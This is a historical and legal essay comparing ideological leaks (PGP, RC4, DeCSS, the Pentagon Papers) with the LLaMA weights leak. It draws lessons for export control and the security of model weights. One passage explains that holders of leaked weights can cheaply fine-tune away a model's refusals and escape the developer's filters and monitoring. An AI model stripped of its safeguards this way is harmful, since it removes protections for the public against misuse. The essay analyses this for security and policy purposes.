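# Ideological leaks of restricted technology and what they imply for model weights

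## What is an ideological leak, and what leaks when model weights do?

In March 2023, a user of the message board 4chan posted a file-sharing link (a torrent) that let anyone download LLaMA, a language model Meta had offered only to approved researchers, government officials and members of civil society. Vice reported that Meta did not deny the leak and stood by its approach of sharing models with researchers.

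An ideological leak is an unauthorised release made mainly on principle, rather than for money, for an employer or under coercion. The leaker usually believes the technology should be free or distrusts the people who hold it. People have given away atomic secrets, intelligence files, encryption software and a program for decrypting DVDs for these reasons since the 1940s. AI model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, have also leaked, as when someone posted LLaMA's weights as a torrent. That leak was ideological if the poster acted mainly on principle, but we cannot tell that from the torrent alone.

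### Theft, spying, whistleblowing and open release

An ideological leak differs from theft for gain and espionage for pay in its motive. An employee who sells a file to a rival and one who posts it for everybody may copy it in the same way. Official guidance barely covers the second employee. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes intentional threats as acts "for personal benefit or to act on a personal grievance". Someone who leaks a technology because they think it belongs to everyone fits neither description, although the agency does list unauthorised disclosure among the harms insiders cause. Employers who screen staff for debts and resentment may therefore miss this kind of leaker.

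Spies also differ from leakers in who receives the secret. A spy gives it to one government, which then has strong reason to keep it from everyone else, while a leaker typically publishes it. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the wartime atomic bomb project, was partly both, because he passed designs to the Soviet Union in secret, as a spy does, but acted out of communist conviction.

Whistleblowing is defined by the content of the disclosure. Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, defines it as intentionally disclosing information about suspected illegal or unethical conduct. *A justification of whistleblowing* (2017) limits it to disclosing corruption that endangers the public. An ideological leak is defined by its motive, so a single act can be both. Edward Snowden's was both when, as a contractor, he gave journalists documents on mass surveillance by the US National Security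 Agency (NSA) in 2013. Bradley Birkenfeld, a banker who received $104 million from the US government for exposing his employer's illegal dealings, was a whistleblower whatever his principles were. Someone who publishes a company's model weights because they think AI should be free is not a whistleblower, because they have exposed no misconduct.

Reverse engineers work out how a product functions from a copy they can lawfully get, so they don't betray a confidence. The programmers behind DeCSS, the 1999 program that decrypts DVDs, took apart a commercial software player this way, but the industry's licensing body still sued people who posted the program for misusing its trade secrets. Philip Zimmermann is also hard to classify as a leaker, because he wrote the encryption program PGP himself and took nothing from an employer. After he gave it away in 1991, federal investigators looked into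 whether he had exported it without a licence.

An owner can also publish the weights file in an authorised open release, which makes the model an open-weight model. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, reports for the magazine Nanfengchuang that the Chinese company DeepSeek put the complete weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro online under the permissive MIT licence. Downloading an open-weight model is lawful and ordinary, which is part of why a leaked file can pass unnoticed among legitimate ones.

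These distinctions affect the count of known cases. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing press reports on LLaMA and on a model from the French company Mistral. Yet Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The two statements are easiest to reconcile if passing on a file one was allowed to have counts as a leak but not as theft.

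Such a recipient is still an insider, meaning anyone with authorised access, including contractors, customers and licensed researchers as well as employees. CISA's definition is about as broad, and includes vendors, repair staff and people whose access has ended. The breadth matters because the weak point is often someone who isn't an employee. Snowden worked for a contractor, and according to Futurism's *Loose Lips*, someone with early access to LLaMA most likely leaked it. The 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed about many threats to model weights but generally agreed that insiders were a significant one.

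### Four ways to restrict a technology

Governments and companies restrict technology through classification, export control, trade secrecy, and licence or access agreements. A leak can violate one of these restrictions without violating the others.

A government classifies information when it judges that disclosure would damage national security. People cleared to see the information have a duty to keep it secret, and in the United States an insider who leaks it commits a crime. The passage of espionage law that Delmas quotes applies to anyone who knowingly passes classified information to an unauthorised person or publishes it to the country's harm, so its wording could cover a newspaper. Delmas attributes the breach of duty to the insiders Snowden, Daniel Ellsberg (who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War) and Chelsea Manning (an army analyst who sent about 750,000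 documents to WikiLeaks). The journalists who published from the leaks had not promised secrecy, and press freedom protected them.

Export control requires a licence to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad. It can apply even to people who own the item outright, including its inventor. It is also poorly suited to the internet, where putting a controlled file on a public server makes it available at home and abroad at once.

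Governments have not settled how export control should treat model weights. In January 2025 BIS, the export-control bureau of the US Commerce Department, added a first-of-its-kind control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Developers could not send the weights of models trained with more than a threshold amount of compute to arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia. Elsewhere, only companies headquartered in a favoured first tier of countries could store them, in data centres that met strict security standards. By May 2025 a new administration had said it would not enforce the rule. On 19 November 2026 the bureau removed the classification for weights, leaving US export law with no separate category for them, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*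 (2026).

China, by contrast, is moving to restrict exports. On 16 October 2026, its Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) published draft controls on 23 AI technologies, including large models, and required exporters to register transfers from that day. 荣 reports that the draft restrictions cover a model if it meets any one of three tests: at least 10²⁶ operations of compute, at least two trillion parameters (individual weights), or a place in the world's top ten for capability. Models that developers have already open-sourced are exempt, and future open releases would get automatic licences, according to 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). The ministry's announcement exempts technology that has entered the public domain through open source, academic papers "and other means", but does not specify whether those means include leaks.

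Trade secret law protects commercially valuable information, but only while its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. An employee who takes the secret breaks the law, and so may a competitor who acquires it knowing where it came from. Working it out from a lawfully bought product is generally legal. Unlike classification, trade secret protection may end once enough people know the secret, although the owner can still sue the person who let it out.

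The last form is a contract, in which the owner hands over a copy and the recipient agrees to conditions such as research use only or no redistribution. Meta released LLaMA to applicants on this basis. A recipient who passes the file on breaks the agreement, but people who download it later never signed anything, so the owner needs some other law to act against them. Trade secrecy and contract normally both protect the weights of a closed frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time).

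### What model weights are

A language model converts text into numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The simplest kind of layer computes Wx + b from an input x and applies a fixed function to the result. The weights are the numbers in W and b. They start out more or less random, and during training the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have made the correct next token more likely. All of the model's abilities depend on the resulting weights.

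People write source code line by line, and another programmer can read it and say what each part is for. But the code that runs a language model is fairly short, and nearly all of the model's ability is in its billions of weights. Nobody can learn much by reading through them.

A description of the method, such as a research paper, tells a competent reader how to train a similar model, but the reader must still find the data and pay for the training. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Someone who copies the weights avoids that cost. According to RAND, they still need computing power for inference (running the trained model), which it puts at under half a cent per thousand tokens, and the architecture, the plan of layers into which the weights fit. RAND considers the architecture harder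 to keep secret than the weights, because many more staff need to know it and an engineer can leave with it memorized. An attacker might also infer it from the structure of the weights.

Size is the main practical obstacle, and it has grown. LLaMA came in versions of 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. At the common two bytes per parameter, the largest takes up about 130 gigabytes and the smallest about 14, which a good home computer can handle. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, or 3.2 terabytes at the same precision, about 25 times the size of the largest LLaMA. The file still fits on a single hard drive, but running the model at a useful speed takes a cluster of data-centre chips, which people can rent. RAND argues that the size of frontier models makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. That is plausible when the weights are first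 copied out of the developer's systems, but size helps less after that.

Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. People who use a model through a company's website cannot change how it was trained, but someone who holds the weights can train it further. The refusal is learned behaviour, stored in the weights like everything else the model has learned, so the holder can change it by training the model on examples in which it complies. This process, called fine-tuning, costs a tiny fraction of what the original training did. The developer's other defences, such as filters on its own computers that screen questions and answers, or staff who watch for abuse, do not come with the weights.

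Fine-tuning removes a refusal easily because the underlying ability is already there, but adding knowledge that the model never acquired is much harder. Bengio and colleagues describe evidence that removing harmful material from the training data resists malicious fine-tuning ten times better than defences added afterwards, though it may also weaken useful abilities. OpenAI reported that even adversarially fine-tuned versions of its open-weight gpt-oss models stayed below its threshold for high capability. But a developer takes such precautions when it plans to publish the weights. Bengio and colleagues warn that stolen closed weights might come with none of them, and closed models are on average more capable. Leaking a closed model could therefore well be worse than deliberately releasing an equally capable open one.

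### Documents and working artefacts

Most famous leaks consist of documents, which only have an effect if someone reads, understands and acts on them. The Pentagon Papers mattered because they changed what people believed about the Vietnam War. Even a technical document leaves the hard part to the reader. A country that obtains a bomb design still needs plutonium and the industry to produce it. But people can use a working artefact, such as a program or a set of model weights, as it is, even if they don't understand it. With DeCSS, for instance, people could copy films from DVDs without following its mathematics.

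Source code falls in between, since a programmer can both study it and compile it into a running program. Weights are close to a pure artefact. The public can learn very little from them about how a company has behaved, and would learn far more from an internal memo or a set of test results.

The difference also changes how much care a leaker can take. Delmas holds that a justified government whistleblower should minimise harm by choosing recipients carefully and editing the material, and credits Snowden with doing so through newspapers that withheld dangerous details. An editor can black out an agent's name in a cable, but no comparable edit removes dangerous abilities from a set of weights and reliably keeps them out once the file is public. A careful leaker could choose who receives the weights, but would then have to trust every one of those people.

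Unlike a revelation about past events, a leaked artefact goes out of date. Bengio and colleagues estimated in early 2026 that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. If that gap holds, a leaked frontier model gives its new owners an advantage of some months over the models they could have downloaded legally, and the harm depends largely on what someone could do in that time.

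### Five questions to ask of each case

The cases run from wartime physics to files on 4chan, and the same five questions make them comparable.

1. What did the restriction cover? The answer includes the form of the restriction and whether the thing was a document or a working artefact.
2. Who had access? A secret that five engineers share and a model that hundreds of outside researchers can download have different weak points.
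3. Why did they release it? Leakers' own accounts are the main evidence here, and most leakers gave them after the fact, often with a prosecution in view.
4. How did the institution respond? It may go after the leaker, the people who republish or the copies themselves, or it may change its own practices.
5. Did the restriction survive? A rule can stay on the books long after the thing it covers has become available everywhere, and an institution can lose one secret for good while guarding the next one better, so the answer has to cover the law, the leaked item and whatever the institution still holds.

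## How did programmers defy the export controls on encryption, and what came of it?

Until the end of 1996, the United States kept most encryption software on its Munitions List, along with tanks and body armour, and anyone who wanted to send it abroad needed a licence from the State Department. From 1991 on, some programmers gave encryption software away despite the controls, others printed the code in books to get round them, and a few sued. The government dropped most of the controls in 2000, partly because of the programmers but also for several other reasons.

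### Why encryption was a munition

For decades after the Second World War, hardly anyone except governments bought serious encryption equipment, so officials classed all of it as military. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, argue that they went on doing so long after businesses had come to need it. (Whitfield Diffie helped invent public-key cryptography, so he was hardly neutral.)

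The controls protected American eavesdropping, because encryption can make the foreign communications that the NSA intercepts unreadable. The appeals court opinion in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (Fletcher, 1999) quotes a State Department official who said that if encryption products spread, foreign targets could more easily deny the United States "access to information vital to national security interests".

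Until the 1970s the NSA had cryptography largely to itself, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Then university researchers began publishing on it. In 1977 a man named Meyer wrote to the engineers' society that published their papers, suggesting that publication could amount to illegally exporting weapons. Reporters soon discovered that he worked for the NSA, according to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets*. The Stanford researchers took legal advice and presented their work anyway. The NSA had hoped for legal power over cryptography like that the government claimed over atomic research, but from 1980 it had to settle for a voluntary arrangement in which researchers sent it papers before publication.

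The government still had export control, which proved much more effective. A munitions licence had to name the final customer and took weeks or months to get, and officials weren't legally required to consider whether the buyer could get the same thing elsewhere. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and did not want to maintain a strong version of a product for Americans and a weak one for export, so it often sold the weak version at home as well. Diffie and Landau think that by the 1990s the government valued this effect on encryption at home at least as much as the effect abroad.

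Officials measured strength mainly by the length of the key, the secret number that unlocks a message. An attacker with no better method must try every possible key, and a key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values. Forty bits give about 1.1 trillion, which a personal computer of 1992 could try in about a month. The government's civilian standard, DES, used 56 bits, which makes the search 2¹⁶ (about 65,000) times longer. In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading seller of encryption software, agreed on quick export approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. Keys that short were too weak to protect a company's long-term plans. But even weak encryption could hamper the NSA if enough people used it, because interception equipment has only a fraction of a second to select which messages to record.

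### A leaked paper and a free program

The first notable act of defiance on the internet was the 1989 leak of a paper by Ralph Merkle, a researcher at Xerox. The paper described encryption methods fast enough to run on ordinary computers. Xerox executives said the NSA had asked them not to publish it, though an NSA spokeswoman said the agency had no record of a review. According to *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989), a colleague Merkle had asked to review the paper was worried by the restriction and passed a copy to John Gilmore, an independent computer consultant. Gilmore sent it to more than 8,000 sites on Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups.

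Gilmore (1989) argued in *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available* that no law let the NSA stop him from publishing the paper, since the work was neither classified nor paid for by the government. He also offered printed copies to anyone for $10. The rules exempted published information from export control, so on his reading, publishing the paper made it legal to export. Gilmore faced no charges, and Xerox decided not to sue. Merkle wrote to the sites to say he disagreed with what Gilmore had done.

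This was closer to an insider's leak than the more famous case of PGP, because someone with authorised access passed the paper on out of principle, against the employer's wishes. But Gilmore said Xerox had circulated the paper for months without conditions, and if so, the reviewer may not have broken any promise. Because the leak was a document, a reader who wanted to encrypt anything still had to write the program.

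Philip Zimmermann's PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) was a working program for encrypting email with public-key cryptography. Each user publishes one key, which anybody can use to encrypt a message to them, and keeps secret a second key that decrypts it. Two strangers can therefore write to each other safely without first meeting to exchange a key. Because Zimmermann wrote PGP himself, he defied a restriction without leaking anything.

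Zimmermann released PGP in response to Senate Bill 266 of 1991, according to his sworn 1996 statement, *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*. The bill contained a non-binding resolution that, had it become binding law, would have made manufacturers of secure communications equipment build in trap doors for the government. Zimmermann wrote that he wanted Americans to have cryptography before using it became illegal, and that he made PGP free so that it would spread widely, "to inoculate the body politic". A ban would be hard to impose once enough people used it, though the Senate measure failed anyway.

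Zimmermann missed five mortgage payments while writing PGP. According to his *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* (2001), he sent it to two friends on 5 June 1991. Allan Hoeltje posted it to Peacenet, an internet provider for political activists, and Kelly Goen posted it to Usenet and to bulletin boards around the United States. Goen marked the Usenet posting "US only" at Zimmermann's request. Zimmermann says he believed at the time that the tag limited where Usenet carried the file, but it had almost no effect. Throughout the investigation that followed, he maintained that he had not put PGP on the internet, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). This is literally consistent with his later account, since his friends did the posting.

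Zimmermann's intent is less clear. In his sworn statement he wrote about the American public. Twenty-five years later, in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2021) wrote that he had wanted PGP to spread all over the world, especially to people who needed protection from their own governments. He added that he could not say so during the investigation because it would have helped the prosecutor prove intent. He may well have had both aims. Still, lawyers have often advised leakers on how to state their motives, which is a reason to read such statements with caution.

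In September 1992, Zimmermann and a team of volunteers released a much improved version of PGP in ten foreign languages. Shortly afterward, Customs began investigating him on suspicion of breaking the arms export regulations. In November 1994, Customs officers detained him at Dulles airport, near Washington, and questioned him without a lawyer, although he repeatedly asked for one. The case lasted three years and made PGP far better known.

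On 11 January 1996 Michael Yamaguchi, the US Attorney for the Northern District of California, announced that his office would prosecute nobody over the Usenet posting, and declined to explain why. In *News Release*, the defence lawyer Dubois (1996) revealed that a second person had also been under investigation and offered several guesses about the decision. Zimmermann might have broken no law, or the government might have feared that a court would rule either that posting a program on an American site is not an export or that the export law was unconstitutional. Dubois also warned that exporting encryption was still illegal and that anyone else who did it would probably face prosecution.

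### Code on paper, on disk and on T-shirts

Diffie and Landau suspect that a book contributed to the government's retreat. In 1995 MIT Press published *PGP: Source Code and Internals*, a $55 volume containing all the source code needed to build the program. It was set in a typeface that a scanner could read, so a buyer abroad could scan the pages and compile the code into a working copy of PGP. The export rules exempted material in the public domain, and a book on open sale seemed clearly to qualify.

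In January 1995, MIT Press asked the State Department to confirm that encryption code printed in a book could be exported. After getting no reply, it wrote again to say it would publish the book unless it heard back within ten days, and then did so. When Zimmermann made his declaration in July 1996, he still knew of no answer, but he had heard informally that the State Department, the Commerce Department and the NSA could not agree on one. Saying yes would have let anyone export any encryption program by printing it first, while saying no would have left the government defending a ban on a book.

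Philip Karn, an engineer, had already forced officials to rule on a different book. In February 1994 he asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier with source code printed at the back. Within three weeks, officials said they had no jurisdiction over it. A week later he asked about a disk containing the same code, and they said it was a defence article. He appealed twice within the department, lost both times, and sued in September 1995.

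Karn lost in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*. Richey (1996) held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing what the government put on the Munitions List, which left only Karn's constitutional claims. Richey assumed, without deciding, that the code was speech, but reasoned that the government restricted the code because of what it could do and not because of any idea in it. American courts test such rules fairly leniently. The government needs a substantial interest, and the rule must restrict speech no more than that interest requires. Karn objected that foreigners could already get the code from the book or the internet, so the ban protected nothing. Richey refused to consider this objection because he thought judging the danger of exports was a foreign policy matter for the president.

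Richey found it rational to treat the book and the disk differently, because Karn conceded that using the printed code took more time and effort. The government could not keep the knowledge from anyone, but it could make the working program slightly harder to obtain. For a program of a few hundred pages, the obstacle was trivial. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned printed PGP source code that had left the United States legally as books, and used it to release an international version. The weights of even the smallest LLaMA would fill millions of pages, so nobody will repeat this with a language model, or need to while weights can be sent over the internet.

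Other programmers used the same gap to mock the rules. In 1995 the British programmer Adam Back fitted the RSA encryption algorithm into a few lines of Perl code. People added the lines to their email signatures and printed them on T-shirts, with a warning that the shirt was a munition. The warning had some basis in law, because the Commerce Department's later rules counted showing controlled software to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Those rules exempted printed code, but the government reserved the right to restrict print that was easy to scan.

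### RC4: a company secret on a mailing list

Of the early leaks, RC4's most resembles a leak from an AI company, because the secret belonged to a firm and the person who released it had no claim to it. Ron Rivest designed the encryption algorithm for RSA Data Security, which kept it as a trade secret and licensed it to Microsoft, Apple, Lotus and Novell, among others. RC4 uses the key to shuffle a table of 256 bytes, generates a stream of seemingly random bytes from the table, and combines that stream with the message. The code fits on about a page.

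On 9 September 1994, someone sent the source code to the Cypherpunks, a mailing list for opponents of government controls on encryption. According to bal (1994), in *NYT/Markoff article on RC4*, they used an anonymous remailer, a service that strips the sender's name from an email. Four days later the code appeared on Usenet, where An0nYm0Us UsEr (1994), in *RC4 ?*, introduced it as compatible with RSA's own toolkits. Programmers who tested it agreed.

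RSA posted a warning that called the publication illegal and "a gross abuse of the Internet". Its president, Jim Bidzos, said the FBI and the Customs Service were investigating. *RSA Data Security Says Exposed Code Poses No Threat* (King, 1994) reported that he also said customers were in no danger. Both statements could be true, because a good cipher stays secure when everyone knows how it works, as long as the keys stay secret. Bidzos saw an advantage in the publication, since some customers had suspected RSA of hiding a trap door in the code and could now check for themselves. A developer whose model weights leaked could not offer the same reassurance, because the weights are what it was keeping secret.

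How the poster got the code is still uncertain. King wrote that someone had apparently violated a nondisclosure agreement, which would make it an insider's leak. *Putting the Genie Back in the Bottle* (Dr. Dobb's Journal, 1994) reports that RSA showed the source code to anyone willing to sign such an agreement, so many people could have leaked it. Gilmore (1994), in *RC4*, thought it more likely that someone had worked the algorithm out from one of the many products that contained it. He pointed out that RSA could compare the layout and variable names of the posted code with its own, and took the company's silence to mean that they did not match. The argument is reasonable but not decisive, because a careful licensee would have rewritten the code before posting it. RSA disputed that anyone had reverse-engineered the algorithm.

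The poster's motive and method are both uncertain. The choice of mailing list suggests that the poster sympathised with the Cypherpunks, but a licensee with a grudge might have chosen it too. If the poster was a reverse engineer who had signed no agreement, the release may have been lawful.

According to *RC4 article in Saturday (Sept 17) New York Times* (1994), a summary posted to the Cypherpunks list, Bidzos suggested that RSA had agreed to keep the algorithm secret in return for permission to export the 40-bit version, and speculated that the NSA might now withdraw that permission. Companies nevertheless went on exporting products with 40-bit RC4, including Netscape's web browser. By December 1994 the code was on servers around the world, and RSA was thinking of patenting its next cipher, RC5. A patent would protect RC5 even though everyone could read how it worked. Researchers who studied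 the published RC4 algorithm found weaknesses serious enough that the internet's standards body prohibited RC4 in web encryption in 2015.

### Bernstein and Junger

Unlike the anonymous poster, Daniel Bernstein asked for permission first. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had noticed that the regulations controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a short, scrambled output that nobody can practically reverse. He thought the distinction was silly. If a secret key is mixed into the input, outsiders cannot predict the output, so a program can use it to disguise a message. He wrote a short program called Snuffle to show how, and described the method in an academic paper.

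The State Department told Bernstein he would need a licence to export the program or the paper, though it later relented on the paper. After a long correspondence got him nowhere, he sued in February 1995. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* sets out the sequence. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel ruled for the first time that source code counts as speech under the First Amendment, and in December she held that the arms regulations were an unconstitutional prior restraint. Just before that ruling, the government moved control of most encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Bernstein amended his complaint, and in August 1997 Patel struck down the new rules as well, although her order did not take effect during the appeal.

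On 6 May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld her decision two to one. Fletcher's majority opinion has three steps.

1. Source code is expression. People write it to be read, and cryptographers use it to state ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government replied that source code is different because it can control a computer. Fletcher answered that a computer cannot run source code until someone compiles it, and that speech does not lose its protection because it is also useful.
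2. The licensing rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion. They could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, and the rules gave no further guidance. An official could use such a power to silence critics, and Fletcher cited evidence that companies were already keeping their complaints to themselves.
3. The rules lacked the safeguards that a prior restraint requires. Officials had 90 days to decide, but they could refer an application to the president, who had no deadline. No court could review a refusal.

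The majority therefore held that the rules were a prior restraint that violated the First Amendment. It expressed no opinion on object code, the compiled form that computers run and few people can read. Model weights are closer to object code than to source code in this respect. The government also did not argue that publishing Snuffle would immediately endanger national security, which is one of the few grounds on which courts may accept a prior restraint. That argument would have been weak, because Bernstein had left out the hash function and the program could not encrypt anything without one. A government trying to stop the publication of a frontier model's weights would have a better chance with it.

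The panel's ruling lasted less than five months, though people often cite it as establishing that code is speech. On 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew it so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The Commerce Department issued much looser rules in January 2000, before those judges could hear it, and in April the court sent the case back to Patel. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome. In July 2003 Patel ruled against him because he no longer had standing, meaning he could not show the kind of injury that entitles a person to sue.

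A ruling in an Ohio case did survive. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to put encryption programs on a website for his students, and in 1998 a district judge held that such code was too functional to be speech. The Sixth Circuit appeals court reversed that decision in April 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but that courts may also weigh what the code does, including any threat to national security. It did not decide whether the export rules were valid, because they had just changed. Even when code counts as speech, people do not always have the right to post it, as a defendant named Corley found a year later in the litigation over DeCSS.

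### Did defiance end the controls?

Zimmermann (in his 2021 account) credits PGP with starting the political fight that ended the controls. He is an interested witness, but he has some support. He recalls a retired NSA official, Robert Morris Sr., telling him in 2004 that the agency had worried less about the program than about its source code, which would teach many people to write strong encryption. The dates are harder to fit. PGP was free all over the world from 1991, and the government kept the main controls until 2000. In between it did make concessions, but mostly to companies:

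- In late 1996 it eased the rules for financial institutions and for companies that promised to build in "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain keys, as the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records.
- In September 1998 it allowed freer export of products with 56-bit keys and largely gave up on key recovery.
- In January 2000 it stopped treating key length as a major factor. Companies could export most retail products after a single technical review, and people who posted open-source code on the web only had to notify the government.

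Commercial pressure explains this sequence better. By the late 1990s most potential customers for American software were abroad, online shopping had made encryption valuable to everyone, and buyers wanted 128-bit keys. In 1999 a bill to loosen the controls passed all five House committees with jurisdiction over it and was heading to a vote when Vice President Al Gore announced that the government would change the rules itself. Diffie and Landau note that Gore was running for president and needed Silicon Valley's support. By acting first, the administration also kept the power to change the rules again. The military also wanted a change because it hoped to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, which export control was keeping weak.

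The companies' case was stronger because European and Asian firms were selling the encryption that American firms could not export, and officials struggled to explain whom the controls were stopping. Karn had made the same argument in court without success, but Congress was free to consider it. The government tried to persuade other countries to adopt similar limits, and in 1998 it won an agreement among 33 of them. Then Europeans learned more about Echelon, an American-led interception network, and many concluded that they needed strong encryption to protect themselves from the United States. When the European Union freed exports to its members and close partners in June 2000, Washington matched it within weeks.

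Litigation is another proposed explanation for the change. In *On 40-bit encryption*, Harris (2014), a contributor to a cryptography mailing list, thought the Bernstein case was the main reason. The government did seem keen to avoid a final judgment. It moved responsibility for encryption to another department shortly before one ruling and rewrote the rules before another, and Diffie and Landau say officials feared that the Supreme Court would strike down the controls on source code. But Bernstein's victories concerned only source code, so they can't explain why the government also freed the compiled products that Microsoft and Netscape sold, which was the larger concession.

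Defiance probably had the most influence on the new rules for published source code. The old system depended on each program having an identifiable manufacturer that would obey because it had something to lose. That did not work for volunteers scattered around the world, few of whom asked for licences. The government could have prosecuted them one at a time, but the Zimmermann case had shown how unattractive that was. By 2000 it was giving up a control over open-source code that it had largely failed to enforce.

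The companies, unlike the programmers, had obeyed the export controls. Anyone who wanted PGP could have it, yet in 2000 Diffie and Landau described the share of the world's communications protected by encryption as minuscule, partly for technical and commercial reasons and partly because of political opposition. Most people used whatever encryption came with their software, and export controls had kept that weak for nearly a decade after PGP became freely available. After the government relaxed the rules, there was little support for restoring them. A few weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption. Neither the Bush administration nor any other member of Congress joined him, and he quietly dropped the idea.

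## Why could the film industry not recall the DVD decryption program?

Export controls also weakened the encryption on DVDs. The Content Scrambling System (CSS), which the film and electronics industries adopted in 1996, kept to the 40-bit limit. In *The Norwegian DVD case* (2003), the Norwegian appeal judges Skjæggestad, Stavang and colleagues relied on an expert who found that CSS gave only about 16 bits of effective protection, which left an attacker some 65,000 keys to try.

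In October 1999 a Norwegian teenager published DeCSS, a free program that decrypts DVDs. The studios sued an American magazine for posting it and won at trial and on appeal, but the program stayed available because other people already had copies. The studios also could not easily change the encryption. More than five million American households owned DVD players by 2000, and a new scheme might have made those players obsolete, as Judge Lewis Kaplan noted in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (S.D.N.Y. 2000).

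### How one player exposed every disc

The Oslo first instance court's *Jon Johansen Court Decision* (2003) describes the layers of encryption in CSS. A title key encrypts the film, and a disk key encrypts the title key. The disc carries many copies of the disk key, each encrypted with a different one of about 400 player keys. Every licensed maker of DVD players received at least one player key, and a player needs only one to unlock the disk key, then the title key, then the film. This let any licensed player play any disc, but it also meant that anyone who extracted a single player key could open every disc already on sale.

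The licences therefore required makers to keep their keys confidential and hide them inside their products. A key is fairly easy to hide in a chip but hard to hide in a program on a home computer, because the owner can watch everything the program does. Xing, which made a software player for Windows, had left its keys more or less unprotected.

In theory, the industry could have stopped DeCSS from working on new films. DeCSS relied on a Xing key, so the industry could have left the copy of the disk key that Xing's player used off all future discs. Xing's own player would then also have failed on new films, and DeCSS would still have worked on old discs. Even this remedy became useless within three days. Brian Demsky downloaded DeCSS when it came out on 6 October, wrote a program to find the other player keys, and by 9 October had sent Johansen all 400 or so. This was possible because anyone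 with one player key can recover a disk key and then check guesses at the other player keys against it. Before the end of the year, another programmer, Frank Stevenson, had written a program that cracked CSS in under a second without a player key.

### Who wrote DeCSS, and why

The American courts attributed DeCSS to Jon Johansen, then 15, and two people he knew only by their online nicknames. The Norwegian courts had the chat logs and gave a more exact account. "The nomad", a German, reverse-engineered Xing's player and extracted the decryption method and a key. "mdx" passed the resulting code to Johansen on 22 September 1999. Johansen combined it with code for unlocking DVD drives by Derek Fawcus, a Linux developer, and added an interface that non-programmers could use. He tested the program on about 2.5 per cent of *The Matrix* and put it on his website. Fawcus then complained that the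 program's author had copied his work almost word for word and deleted his copyright notice.

Johansen released only the compiled program and tried to keep its source code secret, because the industry could use it to identify which player key to withdraw. He uploaded the source by mistake on 6 October, removed it the same day and hoped to persuade those who had downloaded it to delete their copies. On 25 October someone posted it anonymously to a mailing list for Linux video developers, which annoyed him, according to the logs.

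Johansen testified that he wanted to play DVDs on Linux, the free operating system. Linux had no licensed player, and open-source programmers, who publish all their code, could not promise to hide the keys. Yet DeCSS ran only on Windows. Johansen explained that Linux could not yet read the file system on DVDs, so someone had to decrypt the film on a Windows machine first. Kaplan was sceptical and cited an analysis that placed the main technical breakthroughs outside the Linux groups. On appeal, the Second Circuit thought the record suggested that Johansen was working towards a Linux player (*Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley*, 2001). Both Norwegian courts acquitted him and the second expressly accepted his motive, but criminal courts must give a defendant the benefit of the doubt, so their findings are weaker evidence of his motive than they seem. The chat logs are better evidence, because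 in them Johansen strongly criticised piracy to people who had no power over him.

Others wanted a program like DeCSS for different reasons. Some enjoyed the challenge. Many disliked region coding, which stopped discs bought in one part of the world from playing in another and helped the studios charge Europeans about twice the American price. Some thought such code should circulate whatever the law said. In July 1999, when an earlier piece of decryption code appeared, a user of the programmers' news site Slashdot urged others to spread it widely, so that "at least it will be out there for others to work with".

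### Letters, injunctions and links

The film industry's lawyers learned of DeCSS on 25 October. Between 4 and 23 November they sent 66 letters demanding that websites and their hosts remove it, and about 25 sites came down, according to the California Court of Appeal's *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004). Johansen took his copy down when a lawyer contacted his father, but put it back the following weekend.

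On 27 December the DVD Copy Control Association (DVD CCA), which licenses CSS, sued the operators of every offending site it could identify. It told a California court that at least 118 web pages, in 11 American states and 11 countries, had carried DeCSS or linked to it, and that about 93 still did. Appeal courts later referred to hundreds of sites by the end of 1999. The two counts could both be right, because the association could count only the pages it had found.

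The lawsuit also prompted more people to spread the program. The next day, protesters came to the courthouse to hand out diskettes and leaflets that supposedly contained the code. Others printed parts of it on T-shirts or held contests for ideas on how to distribute it. Some defendants refused to take it down.

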